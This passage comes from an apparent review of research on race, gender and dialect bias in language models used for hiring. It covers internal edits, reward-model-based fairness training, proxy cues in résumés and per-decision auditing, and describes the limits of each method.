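Correcting bias, which Karvonen and Marks give as the main explanation for the shifts in acceptance under the realistic prompt, can't fully explain why Gemma 3 12B accepted 13.5 percentage points more applicants after the edit. If Black applicants had a 12-point advantage, raising white applicants to the same level would increase the overall rate by only 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap this way would add another 6. The edit must have changed the model's standards for other reasons too, so an employer would need to check whether the edited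 model still picks good candidates.

This method requires access to the model's internal numbers, which customers of GPT-4o or Claude don't have. A model that makes equal decisions may also still distinguish between groups. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026), which used some of the same résumés, found that internal signals affecting hiring rates differed by race and gender even where the decisions didn't directly show it.

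### Training for equal answers

Garg and colleagues' penalty compares two scores, but a chatbot's answers can differ in wording and still give the same advice. Demir and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, using a separate reward model to score the answers.

The reward model was itself biased. When Demir and colleagues paired the same answer with two versions of a prompt, the model scored it higher with the white version in 69% of comparisons and with the male version in 74%. A constant preference like this does no harm in their type of training, which compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave higher scores to answers written for the version of the prompt they were paired with, which taught the chatbot to answer the groups differently.

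They started with a small model trained on conversations that mentioned no people, then trained it further with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its answers became more helpful, but its yes-or-no decisions depended more on race and gender. OpenAI had found fewer stereotypes after reinforcement learning, so the effect probably depends on the reward model and the starting point.

The method closest to that of Garg and colleagues penalised differences in the probabilities of the next word. It kept yes-or-no decisions stable, but longer answers still drifted apart and picked up remarks about the user's group. A better method compared rewards instead of words. Let y be an answer to prompt x about a woman, y′ an answer to the same prompt about a man, and τ(y′) the second answer with its gendered words changed to refer to a woman. Training reduced the difference

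E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))]

where r is the reward, along with the same difference under the man's prompt. Because both rewards use the same prompt, a general preference for one prompt cancels out, and harmless changes in wording cost nothing unless they affect the reward.

Three language-model judges gave this version the highest ratings for equal treatment, and it was about as helpful as the ordinary one. The methods slowed the growth of the bias during reinforcement learning, but none kept the differences as small as they had been before it.

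### People who signal their group in other ways

Dialect is a hard test for these methods because there is no single word to mask. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had models rate tweets for twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The tweets came in 2,019 pairs with the same meaning, one in African American English and one in standard English. The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the score it had originally given the standard one.

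Kondapally and colleagues trained a model directly on dialect pairs. When it rated tweets separately, the average difference between dialects shrank for about half the traits and grew for others, though the paper's summaries are inconsistent about which traits improved. When it rated both versions of a tweet side by side, as an employer might compare two applicants, the difference grew for eight of the twelve traits. There is even less reason to expect a model trained only to ignore names to treat dialects equally.

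Résumés contain many signals of identity besides names. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés written for Singapore. The models inferred applicants' ethnicity partly from languages and their gender partly from hobbies. Résumés with cues for Chinese or white men did better than those with cues for Malay or Indian women. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that nine open models could recover an applicant's background perfectly from prominent cues and differed only when the cues were faint.

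A name-swap measure can't detect any of this. Suppose a model takes four points off an applicant's score for a Malay name and another four for a Malay youth club on the résumé. Hiding names reduces the penalty for an applicant with both from eight points to four, while the measured gap falls from four to zero. An applicant with an English name and the same club loses four points before and after. Training the model to bring the name-swap gap to zero doesn't prevent it from relying more heavily on the club.

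Correcting individual decisions has a similar limit. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes a system that flags decisions that would change if a person's protected attributes, and obvious stand-ins for them, were different. On American census data, women received the favourable outcome at 0.078 times the rate of men. Correcting every flagged decision raised this ratio to 0.449, well below the 0.80 that a common rule of thumb requires. The paper attributes the remaining gap to features such as education and hours worked, which also differ between men and women. Some of that gap may be justified, so the ratio alone doesn't prove the corrected decisions are unfair.

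Removing every signal of identity is rarely possible. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) reports that language models could still guess an applicant's gender better than chance after the researchers neutralised both obvious and subtle cues. Removing more would also hide the applicant's strengths and experience. For example, an employer who deletes Malay from a list of languages hides a clue to ethnicity, but also a skill the job may require.
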